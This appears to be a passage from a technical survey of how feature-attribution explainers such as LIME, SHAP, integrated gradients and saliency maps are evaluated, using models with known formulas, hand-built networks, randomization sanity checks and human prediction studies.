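The log-odds therefore have one term per feature, as a linear regression does. *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?* (Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2023) takes the terms $w_jx_j$ as the correct attribution. In its example, a logistic regression trained on logical AND has a weight of 0.422 for each feature and an intercept of 0.69. For the input (1,0), the probability is about 0.75 and the correct attribution is (0.422, 0). The model is bad at AND, because it gives a probability above one half for all four inputs, but this doesn't affect the test, since the attribution only has to match the model.

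They do the same for Gaussian naive Bayes, which describes each feature in each class by a bell curve and treats the features as independent within a class. A feature's term in the log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of its value's likelihoods under the two classes. For example, if the curves for the first and second classes have means of −2 and 2, and both have a variance of 2/3, a value of −2 adds 12 to the log-odds of the first class.

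### LIME and SHAP on 40 datasets

Rahnama and colleagues trained linear regressions on 20 tabular datasets, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes models on 20 others. They explained each test prediction with LIME and Kernel SHAP, using 5,000 samples per explanation. They also tested local permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value with values from other rows and averages the change in output. For the classifiers, they gave all three explainers the log-odds instead of the probability. They scored each explanation by Spearman's rank correlation between the absolute values of its attributions and those of the correct terms, which is 1 when the two rankings match.

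| Model explained | LIME | SHAP | Local permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.677 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.115 |

They set a pass mark of about 0.7 and concluded that LIME and SHAP pass for linear regression but that nobody should trust them for high-stakes classification. They suggested two possible reasons for the classification result, that both explainers fit a linear model to probabilities and that classifiers have more complex decision boundaries.

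Neither reason explains the gap for logistic regression. The experiment used log-odds, which for two classes are a linear function of the features, so a model-agnostic explainer cannot distinguish them from the output of a linear regression. The gap must have another cause, and the data are the obvious candidate. On the six classification datasets without categorical features, the average score for logistic regression is 0.84 for LIME and 0.68 for SHAP. On the other 14, it is about 0.01 for both.

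The way the experiment encoded categories may explain much of this. It turned each category into a column of zeros and ones. Suppose the column for "divorced" has a weight of −2 and a quarter of the people in the data are divorced. For someone who isn't divorced, the term $w_jx_j$ is zero, but SHAP gives $-2\times(0-0.25)=0.5$, because it compares that person's log-odds with those of someone with an average value in that column. Most people have zeros in most such columns, so the supposedly correct answer has many ties at zero where SHAP has distinct non-zero values. Numerical columns don't have this problem, because the experimenters had shifted them to have an average of zero. The encoding can't explain everything, since SHAP scored only 0.223 on a spam dataset with 58 numerical features and no categories.

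Averages also hide a lot of variation. On a dataset of census records, the scores of LIME's individual explanations ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. Rescaling the features to run from 0 to 1 lowered LIME's average for logistic regression to 0.165 and raised SHAP's to 0.239, putting SHAP ahead, although the models' accuracy hardly changed. An earlier version of the work, *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues, 2021), reported averages of 0.497 and 0.396 for what appear to be the same 20 classification datasets. On data about the Titanic's passengers, LIME scored 0.779 in the earlier version and −0.017 in the later one. It would be unwise to treat any of these averages as a fixed property of LIME or SHAP.

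### Three answers from one linear model

Rescaling matters because the terms $w_jx_j$ depend on where each feature's zero is set. For example, if a linear model has weights (2, −1) and no intercept, and the features' averages in the data are (0, 3), then at least three attributions for the input (0.1, 3) are correct in some sense.

| Attribution | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
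| Weights, $w_j$ | 2 | −1 | How fast the output changes with the feature |
| Products, $w_jx_j$ | 0.2 | −3 | What the feature's term adds to the output |
| Mean-centred products, $w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$ | 0.2 | 0 | How far the feature moves the output from its average |

Feature 1 ranks first by weight, but feature 2 ranks first by a wide margin when each weight is multiplied by the feature's value. If the mean is subtracted from each value before multiplying, the whole attribution goes to feature 1, because feature 2 has exactly its average value. SHAP returns this last result when the features are independent.

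*OpenXAI* scores explanations of logistic regressions against the weights. Rahnama and colleagues object that the weights are the same for every input, so they don't describe any particular prediction. This is a good objection, but the products of weight and feature value depend on each feature's coding, as in the earlier example of gender. If someone recorded the second feature as its distance from 3 and adjusted the intercept, its product would change from −3 to 0. The 2021 version argues that the log-odds formula gives the only decomposition the model uses, but this is true only for one particular coding.

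Gradients don't provide a neutral answer either. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a feature can have a negative gradient and a positive contribution. For instance, if a feature $x$ enters the model through the term $x(4-x)$, then at $x = 3$ it adds 3 to the output but has a gradient of −2.

Scores based on the products remove any doubt about what the model does, and Rahnama writes in *Evaluating local explanations with MIAS* that they do not suffer from the blame problem. But the test can still be at fault. If SHAP gives feature 2 a zero and the tester's answer is −3, SHAP gets a bad score even though zero is the correct answer to a different question.

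### Probabilities and log-odds

A tester can create another mismatch by explaining the probability and scoring the explanation against the log-odds. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the log-odds of every input that has it. If the log-odds without it are 0, the feature raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88. If the log-odds without it are 4, the probability rises only from 0.982 to 0.998. The feature's effect on the probability depends on the other features, so the model has interactions on the probability scale that are absent in log-odds.

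SHAP attributions can differ depending on whether they explain a model's log-odds or its probability. Take a logistic regression with an intercept of 0 and two on/off features with weights of 4 and 2. With both features on and a baseline of (0,0), the SHAP attribution is (4, 2) for the log-odds and about (0.30, 0.20) for the probability. The first feature is twice as important as the second for the log-odds, but only about 1.5 times as important for the probability. Both attributions are right, but a lender who tells applicants about changes in their probability of approval would need the one for the probability.

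### Additive models with interactions

Linear models have no interactions, and real black boxes usually do. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, therefore use models that are sums of more complicated pieces,

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each piece $f_j$ depends on a small set of features $D_j$. The value of each piece is known, but a piece that depends on two features has no correct split between them. They deal with this by comparing sums. If the model has a piece that depends on features 1 and 2, they add up the explainer's attributions for both features and compare the total with the value of the piece. Where pieces share features, they merge them and compare one larger total.

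They also convert the explanations to a common convention before comparing them. SHAP describes departures from the average, so they add the average contributions back. LIME gives slopes, so they multiply each slope by the feature's value.

The table shows the cosine distance between explanations and correct answers on real data. The distance is 0 when the two have the same proportions and 1 when they are perpendicular. A generalised additive model, or GAM, is a sum of smooth curves, and the additive networks use a small neural network for each term of the sum. MAPLE fits a linear model to training examples weighted by a random forest. Partial dependence averages the model's output over the data with one feature held at its value.

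| Dataset and model | SHAP | LIME | MAPLE | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, GAM | 0.001 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.340 |
| House prices, additive network | 0.001 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| Reoffending, GAM | 0.000 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.821 |
| Reoffending, additive network | 0.001 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.328 |
| Credit, GAM | 0.003 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.795 |
| Credit, additive network | 0.001 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.761 |
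| Digits, additive network | 0.049 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.660 |

SHAP's success is less impressive than it looks, because exact SHAP values always pass this test if SHAP replaces removed features without regard to the remaining ones. After pieces that share features are merged, each feature belongs to only one piece. Whatever order the features are added in, the output changes caused by a piece's features add up to the piece's value at the input minus its average over the data. Adding the average back gives the piece's exact value, however its features interact. Any error must therefore come from estimating the SHAP values or the averages. That would explain why SHAP's largest error is on images of digits, which have by far the most features to sample.

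LIME has the opposite problem. Suppose one piece of the model is $x^2$ and the feature's value is 3, so the piece contributes 9. The best straight line near that point is $6x-9$, so LIME's slope should be 6, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives 18. The −9 goes into LIME's intercept, so even a perfect description of the model's local behaviour gives twice the piece's contribution. Some of LIME's large errors on the curved GAMs probably come from converting slopes to contributions in this way.

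Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, a version of SHAP that allows for correlated features, did worse than ordinary SHAP, with errors of 0.111 and 0.209 on house prices. But SHAPR fills in removed features with likely values, like the data-focused version that gave credit to body mass index in a model that never used it. A test against the model's formula will penalise credit to unused features even if the user wanted it.

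They also generated 2,000 artificial formulas. Disagreement with the correct answers grew for all explainers as the formulas had more features, more interactions, and more features per interaction. LIME failed to produce any explanation for many of the harder formulas, which is the only reason its curve appears to improve with the number of features. SHAP's growing errors are evidence about how much accuracy is lost by estimating Shapley values, not about the Shapley rule itself.

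Comparing sums also makes the test lenient. In the larger-of-two model at (1,1), the only piece depends on both features, so attributions of (1/2, 1/2), (1, 0) and (100, −99) all get a perfect score. The 2021 version of the paper includes a second score that helps detect this by measuring how well the explainer's features match the model's pieces. This score is 1 for an exact match and 1/2 here.

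Including interactions in the explanation would avoid the merging. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) define a family of explanations that runs from ordinary Shapley values to a full decomposition of the function, depending on how many features may share a term. With a baseline of (0,0), the full decomposition of the larger-of-two model at (1,1) gives 1 to each feature and −1 to the pair. Splitting the −1 equally between the features gives the Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2). The choice also matters for explanations of whole models. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) found that different additive methods treat a model's non-additive parts differently.

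### How to measure closeness

Even when testers agree on one correct attribution, such as (0.50, 0.45, 0.05), they still need a way to measure how close an explanation comes to it.

| Explanation | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | **0.07** | **0.99** | 0.5 |
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | 0.56 | 0.79 | **1** |

The first explanation is nearly right about every feature but reverses the order of two that are almost equally important. The second gets the order right but nearly everything else wrong, making a feature that accounts for almost half the total look negligible. A developer who reads only the order would prefer the second, but the first is better for almost any other purpose.

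The choice of similarity measure changes how explainers rank in published tests. For logistic regression, Rahnama and colleagues found that LIME was best by rank correlation, local permutation importance by cosine similarity, and SHAP by Euclidean distance. In Carmichael and Scheirer's experiments on artificial formulas, the order of LIME and MAPLE reversed when Euclidean distance was used instead of cosine distance.

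Rahnama and colleagues prefer rank correlation for tabular data because software usually lists features in order of importance and because it can compare explainers that use different units. They acknowledge that it works badly when many features hardly matter, since the order of those features is then mostly noise. Because they use absolute values, an explanation's score also doesn't drop when it reports a harmful feature as helpful. The 0.7 pass mark is very strict when there are few features. One of their datasets has only three, so a single explanation without ties can score only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and swapping two adjacent features in the correct ranking lowers the score to 0.5, which fails.

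### Networks with weights set by hand

Simple formulas differ greatly from image networks. To narrow the gap, Zhang and colleagues built convolutional networks for *AttributionLab* and set every weight themselves. One has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, and it identifies the most common colour among coloured patches on a plain background.

The network is built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Combining three of them as

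$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

gives 1 if the whole number $x$ is greater than $i$, and 0 otherwise. Subtracting $I_{>N}$ from $I_{>N-1}$ then gives a unit that is 1 only when $x=N$. A pixel's colour consists of three whole numbers for red, green and blue. The network adds the three matching units, subtracts 2 and applies ReLU again, so the result is 1 only if all three numbers match the target colour. Later layers count the matching pixels of each colour, and a final step turns the counts into probabilities.

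Because of this construction, every pixel in a patch matters equally and the background doesn't matter. Pixels of the predicted colour raise that colour's probability, and pixels of other colours lower it. Zhang and colleagues measured precision, the share of an explanation's total attribution that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the relevant area that the explanation covers. They combined the two into an F1 score and set the pass mark at 0.5.

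- DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, passed when they ignored signs. It failed when they checked positive and negative contributions separately.
- LIME's result depended on the software that divided the image into patches. It failed with one program, passed with a second at 0.5 but not at 0.6, and passed at both levels with a third.
- Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the baseline was the actual background colour, (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black, (0, 0, 0).
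- GradCAM and two methods based on masking passed, but only for positive contributions, and Zhang and colleagues blurred the correct answer to allow for their coarse heatmaps.

The LIME result points to a problem with how the explainer divides an image into patches. LIME gives every pixel in a patch the same score, even if only some of them are relevant. Users can fix this by choosing better patches, but on an ordinary photograph they wouldn't know which division was right.

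The failure with a black baseline is harder to interpret because the network might respond to black. If it does, replacing black with the background colour would change the output, and crediting the background would be correct. Here the designers could declare one baseline the true one because they had decided what counts as background.

### Testing the tests

Because Zhang and colleagues knew the correct answers, they could also test the scores that researchers use on ordinary networks. They gave the network a second mode to imitate the erratic behaviour of trained networks on inputs unlike their training data. Any pixel that has neither a target colour nor the background colour switches on extra channels, which feed into the counting layers through random connections. Normal images contain no such pixels, so the network works as before unless a test fills in a pixel with any other colour.

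They ranked the explainers by F1 score and by each of three common tests: insertion, deletion and Sensitivity-N. Sensitivity-N is essentially the faithfulness correlation described earlier, computed for sets of $N$ features. The table shows the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the F1 ranking, which is based on the correct answers.

| Test | Normal network | Network disturbed by unfamiliar colours |
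|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.81 | 0.65 |

All three tests got worse, and insertion became useless. This is much cleaner evidence than comparing two trained networks could provide, because the experimenters changed only the response to unfamiliar colours. The size of the drops depends on how strongly they disturbed the network, so the numbers may differ for a trained one.

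Even without any disturbance (first column), insertion had a correlation of only 0.42 with the correct ranking, so unfamiliar inputs can't account for all of the disagreement. Part of it may come from the F1 score, which treats the relevant pixels as a region to cover, whereas insertion depends only on their order. Chance could also contribute, because there was only a modest number of explainers to rank.

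### One behaviour at a time

Software engineers use unit tests to check small pieces of a program separately. *XAI-Units* applies this idea to explainers. Most of its tests for tabular data pair artificial data with a small hand-built network that has one potentially troublesome behaviour. The benchmark obtains the correct attributions by replacing inputs with a baseline value, usually zero. The table gives the average squared error for four of the networks.

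| Explainer | Weighted sum | Cancelling features | Meaningful zeros | Logical AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.000 | 0.355 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.000 | 0.064 |

Shapley value sampling and Kernel SHAP both estimate Shapley values. On logical AND, Kernel SHAP's error is more than 30 times that of Shapley value sampling, so most of it probably comes from the estimation rather than from Shapley values themselves. Taking more samples could reduce it.

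In the network with cancelling features, one feature can switch off the effect of another. A simple version is $\text{ReLU}(x-10c)$ with $x=1$ and $c=1$. The output is 0, the same as at the baseline of (0,0), but it would be 1 if $c$ were 0. The Shapley rule gives $x$ a half and $c$ minus a half, which shows that the two features work against each other. Integrated gradients gives both features zero because the output is flat along the line from the baseline. Both sets of attributions correctly sum to zero, the change in output from the baseline. But if $x$ were a patient's fever and $c$ a drug that lowers it, a doctor who saw only the integrated gradients result would not learn that the drug was masking the fever.

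Heart rate is the example behind the "meaningful zeros" network. A heart rate of 0 is the most important fact about a patient, but any method that multiplies by the feature's value will assign it zero importance. Rahnama and colleagues' correct answer, $w_jx_j$, would also be zero here. So an explainer could get a perfect score for this feature on one benchmark and fail on the other, although both use models with known formulas.

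*XAI-Units* also exposed a bug in the widely used Captum library's implementation of DeepLIFT. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they have no effect on the probabilities and should get no credit. Captum's DeepLIFT had an average error of 62.9 on this network. The original method recommends explaining the scores before they are converted to probabilities, then applying a correction, but Captum applied the correction to the probabilities. Explaining the unconverted scores reduced the error to 0.991, and adding the correction brought it to zero. On a network whose workings were unknown, researchers might easily have blamed the method or the model instead of the code.

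The benchmark's text test returns to a trained model, a small language model fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. On a version trained to do this very reliably, removing one word at a time got a perfect score of 1.000 for locating the trigger, compared with 0.669 for Shapley value sampling, 0.367 for LIME and 0.040 for integrated gradients. On a less reliable version, no method scored above 0.08. That model's weights were not set by hand, so the low scores could reflect what it had learned rather than faults in the methods. The same doubt affects tests with planted features.

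### From simple models to complex ones

Zhang and colleagues define a method as faithful for a class of models if its score reaches a chosen threshold for *every* model in the class. A single failure therefore refutes a claim of general faithfulness, which no number of passes can prove. This is a sensible use of known models because developers of model-agnostic explainers claim that their methods work for any model. But a failure counts only against the explainer as the tester configured it, and only if the correct answer matches what the explainer is supposed to compute.

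Rahnama and colleagues argue that an explainer that is inaccurate on simple models is very unlikely to be accurate on complex ones. The cancelling features are a partial counterexample, because integrated gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built network but 0.060 on networks trained for the same task. *XAI-Units* suggests that trained networks may spread the cancellation over many units, so the gradient rarely falls to zero. Hand-built networks can also be odd in ways that trained ones are not. In Zhang and colleagues' colour network, for example, a pixel stops counting if its red value changes from 255 to 254.

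Successes on simple models carry over to complex ones even less well. A linear regression has the same slope everywhere, so LIME's assumption that the model is nearly linear close to the input holds exactly. It also has no interactions, so there are no joint effects for SHAP to divide among features. The test therefore leaves out the difficulties that make explanations of complex models doubtful. Carmichael and Scheirer note that typical neural networks have more interactions, among more features, than the models on which they saw errors grow.

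Passing a test on a known model is more useful if that model contains the difficulty expected in the real one. In the earlier example, either of two debts is enough for a rejection. A lender could build a small model with that property and run the explainer on it, but would first have to decide which attribution to count as correct.

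## Tests with scrambled models and human judges

Tests on known models need a list of correct attributions, but two other kinds of test do not. In the first, experimenters scramble the model and check whether its explanations change. In the second, they give explanations to people and measure what those people can do with them.

### Scrambling a network

An edge detector is an image-processing tool that traces outlines without using a model. Its output can still look much like an explanation of an image classifier, because the outline of a bird is also a believable reason for the answer "bird". Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to catch explainers that behave like edge detectors. If an explanation stays the same when the model changes, it can't contain much information about the model.

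For the main test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input. After each step they explained the same image again and measured how similar the new explanation was to the original. In a variant, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the others intact. For the second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the real labels.

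Gradients and GradCAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which multiplies GradCAM's heatmap by guided backpropagation's, failed because their heatmaps hardly changed however many layers were randomized. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The ranking of its attributions lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, but the shape of the bird in the photograph stayed visible after many more layers had been randomized.

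Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and its baseline. In a picture of a handwritten digit the background is zero, so with a baseline of zero the background gets no credit whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape always shows in the heatmap. This isn't an error, because a pixel that equals its baseline has nothing to contribute. But someone looking at the heatmap may mistake the shape for evidence of what the network learned.

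Adebayo and colleagues did not test LIME or SHAP, so Akhavan Rahnama overstates the outcome by describing it as a failure of most explainers, including model-agnostic ones. LIME and SHAP work from the model's outputs alone, so their explanations would probably change if those outputs did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every explainer it tested that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responded to scrambled weights.

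### What a scrambled network still does

Akhavan Rahnama objects that scrambling may not damage the network enough. Networks can learn accurate knowledge even from corrupted labels, so a scrambled network might still make meaningful predictions. The explainer would then be blamed for an explanation that rightly stayed the same.

The networks trained on shuffled labels did no better than guessing on new images, so their predictions were not meaningful. More importantly, the test only requires that the scrambled network compute a different function from the original. Even if a scrambled network were still excellent but used other features, a good explainer should report those features.

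Scrambling a model should change its explanation only if it changes the function in a way that the explanation describes. Suppose scrambling turns a model that returns the larger of its two features into one that returns the smaller. With a baseline of (0,0), the correct SHAP attribution at (1,1) is (1/2, 1/2) for both models. At (3,1), it is (2.5, 0.5) for the first model and (0.5, 0.5) for the second. A tester should therefore use many inputs and check how much the model has changed before blaming an explainer for giving the same explanation.

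Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that scrambling from the output downwards often changes less than one would expect. The network is $f(x)=g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the intact lower part and $g$ is the scrambled upper part. If $\phi$ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does $f$, whatever $g$ is, so a faithful explanation has to give that pixel zero before and after scrambling.

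Strong signals from the lower part also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues consider a unit that receives two equally large groups of signals through random weights, where every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. They prove that when the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. The image regions that strongly activated the intact layers will therefore usually continue to dominate the output.

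Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, preserve even more, because these connections carry signals past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. The model $x_1+wx_2$ is a very small example, since its first feature skips the weight. If scrambling changes $w$ from 0.5 to −0.5, the correct attribution at (3,1), with a baseline of (0,0), goes from (3, 0.5) to (3, −0.5). An explainer whose attributions changed much more than that would be wrong, but it would do better on the scrambling test.

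This is a stronger form of Akhavan Rahnama's objection, because the scrambled network only has to resemble the original, even if it performs badly. Binder and colleagues accept the test as a yes-or-no check of whether scrambling affects an explanation, but they reject using the amount of change to rank explainers. That seems right. An explainer that returned new random numbers on every run would pass easily, so passing is very weak evidence of faithfulness. Researchers still sometimes treat it as stronger evidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on a new image model and took the low similarity as a sign that the model uses the highlighted regions.

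### Whether the task hides the difference

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the original experiments. The task determines both which images the tester explains and which parts of them the trained network must use. In common image datasets, the only object in the picture is usually also the one the network must identify. A picture of a handwritten digit, for example, contains only the digit. A trained network responds to the digit, and a random one may too, so a heatmap that highlights the digit could be right for both.

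They built tasks in which a trained network has to rely on a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a chosen group of classes determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that mattered, and its heatmaps differed visibly from those of a random network. Plain gradients did equally well.

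These results refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They don't show that it is accurate, because Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye and checked only whether they highlighted the right object. Two networks can both rely on a digit but use its strokes quite differently. An explainer that marks the whole digit for both identifies the right region but doesn't tell a developer which strokes count for a 3 and against an 8. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, done carefully, may be so easy to pass that it can't distinguish between explainers.

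### Noise and missing signs

The score also depends on how the tester measures similarity. A common choice for images is the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares two heatmaps patch by patch. One of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the attributions in the two patches, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the heatmaps are unrelated noise, the covariance is around zero and the whole factor is close to zero. Noise therefore gets nearly the best score possible. Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may explain part of their success in 2018.

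Taking absolute values has the opposite effect. Yeh and colleagues scrambled only the final layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the explanations from before and after, once with signs and once with absolute values. The last column is for the attribution that minimises infidelity when the test removes square patches.

| Rank correlation after scrambling | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Integrated gradients | Best attribution |
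|---|---|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.28 |

Every explainer passes comfortably when the attributions keep their signs, but the first three look much less responsive to the model when the signs are removed, although the network and the underlying attributions are the same. A linear model shows how this can happen. If scrambling changes its weights from (2, −1) to (−2, 1), the signed gradient reverses but the absolute gradient stays the same. In the ResNet, the final layer determines which internal features count for or against a class, while the layers below keep responding to the same pixels.

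The second row is the relevant one for people who see only a heatmap of absolute values, because they lose the information that changed, but neither row is the true score. The correlation of 0.57 isn't necessarily a fault in the gradient, because most of the network was still intact. For the same reason, the 0.28 in the last column doesn't prove that the best attribution is more faithful, though Yeh and colleagues take it as support for that view.

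### Two repaired versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two fixes. The first reduces the advantage that noisy explanations have by averaging each explanation over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing explanations. Gradients and SmoothGrad then scored worse, while guided backpropagation's score barely changed. The largest gap in SSIM between explainers shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

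The second repair drops the comparison between heatmaps. It measures how complex an explanation is, using the entropy $\xi$ of a histogram of its attribution values, and asks how much the complexity rises once the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{after})-\xi(\text{before})}{\xi(\text{before})}.$$

The reasoning is that a random network gives uncertain outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should look more disordered. Guided backpropagation scored better on this measure than gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 verdict. Every explainer's output changed at least somewhat, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

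The second repair also has a serious weakness, because a histogram doesn't record which feature has which value. If scrambling changes an attribution from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the explanation is completely reversed, but the entropy is the same and the score is zero. A control that assigned random attributions scored lower than it did under the original test, as it should, but in some settings it still scored higher than layer-wise relevance propagation, GradCAM or SmoothGrad.

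Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests themselves. A reliable test should give steady results when the input or the model is disturbed slightly and clearly different results when either is disturbed a lot. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. At least one of the repairs scored higher than the original in all 16 comparisons, often by less than the margin of error, and neither repair scored above 0.74.

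### Asking people to predict the model

Human tests take two main forms. In model replay, also called forward simulation, people see explanations and try to predict the model's output. In the other form, researchers compare explanations with the reasons people would give themselves. This measures plausibility, and it can give a low score to an explainer that accurately describes a bad model. In the 2020 study by Adebayo and colleagues, for example, most people who saw explanations of the dog-breed classifier that relied on backgrounds said the explanations did not highlight the part of the image they had expected. That mismatch was useful information about the classifier, but a score based on resemblance to human reasons would have counted it against the explainer.

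Asking people to rate explanations has similar problems. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated whether heatmaps gave enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted the classification. All the heatmaps used plain gradients, but they came from three networks trained in different ways, so a higher rating might mean that the network is easier to explain or only that the heatmap looks tidier.

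Prediction is a better test of faithfulness because it can show that people have learned something about the model from its explanations, though they may also predict well from what they already knew. Suppose a classifier labels pictures of familiar animals with 95% accuracy. Someone who ignores the explanations and names the animal in each picture will predict the classifier's output correctly 95% of the time, so even a perfect explanation can add only five percentage points. A poor result is just as ambiguous, because the cause could be the human judge as well as the explainer, the model or the test. Akhavan Rahnama notes that the explanations will be blamed if people misunderstand the task.

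People can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the explanation. In the 2020 study, participants who assessed a classifier trained with wrong labels firmly rejected it, with median ratings of 1 or 2 out of 5, but overwhelmingly because its predictions were visibly wrong. The explanations could hardly have helped, since in a related experiment with birds and dogs, heatmaps for mislabelled training images looked much the same as when the labels were correct, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99.

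One remedy is a control group that sees no explanations, which shows how well people can predict a classifier's outputs from prior knowledge alone. The experiments in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), one of which had 242 participants, compared such a group with people who saw explanations while learning about a classifier. A third group saw maps of what stands out in the image, calculated without the classifier, and predicted the classifier's outputs less well than the control group. However, if people who see explanations do no better than the control group, the comparison doesn't show whether the explanations were wrong or just hard to read.

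### The bird, the frog and the caption

Yeh and colleagues' caption study, described earlier as a check on infidelity, removes prior knowledge more cleanly. In one version of the training data, the picture in one half of the image always matched the caption in the other, and the network learned to rely on the picture. It was 90% accurate with the picture alone and 50% accurate with the caption alone. In the other version, the researchers replaced the picture with one from another class 60% of the time. That network learned to rely on the caption, and was 98% accurate with the caption alone and 50% accurate with the picture alone. Both networks were more than 95% accurate on complete images.

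Each participant did eight tasks, one for each combination of network and explainer. The picture and the caption agreed in the images they saw. Both networks would normally answer "frog" for a frog captioned "frog", so knowing what a frog looks like didn't help participants tell whether a network relied on the picture or the caption.

With the lowest-infidelity attribution, which Yeh and colleagues had tailored to the two possible answers, people guessed correctly 28 times out of 32. Independent random guesses would do at least that well about once in 100,000 tries. With each of the three standard explainers, people guessed correctly only 15 to 17 times. When 16 of 32 guesses are correct, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

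It is also unclear why the standard explainers did so badly. Yeh and colleagues say that some explanations highlighted both halves, which made the answer hard to infer. Those explanations may have been wrong, or they may have correctly given some credit to the weaker half because it shifted the network's score a little, even though it couldn't decide the class. A third possibility is that the half that decided the class had the larger total attribution, but people couldn't see this in a speckled heatmap. Adding up the attributions in each half by computer would separate this last possibility from the other two.

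### Two hundred people and a perfect explanation

A larger experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, shows how much of a bad score can come from the human judges. The researchers recruited 200 people online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and falsely told them that an AI was sorting curves into two classes. The researchers had actually added either a peak or a valley to a randomly wandering line, which determined the class. Because the line had bumps of a similar size everywhere, nobody could reliably spot the added one unaided, and knowledge of the world would not help.

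A heatmap marked where the decisive bump was. For one group, it covered exactly the right stretch of the curve. For the other three, the researchers slid it sideways so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted stretch was correct. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more without feedback.

| Share of the heatmap in the right place | Average accuracy | People who could state the rule |
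|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%. The first row is the most informative one for the blame problem, because the average was only 69% even though the explanation was right by construction and there was no model whose behavior could lower the score. Of the 51 people, 23 predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Some of them may not have been trying, but the heatmap also showed only where to look, so people had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. A real explainer might therefore score only 69% in a test like this even if its explanations could not be improved.

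The test was also insensitive to some differences in quality. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a plausible range from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues detected no loss between 70% and 55%, and could rule out one as large as 10 points. Two explainers could therefore differ substantially in faithfulness and get the same score from human judges, especially if both are poor.

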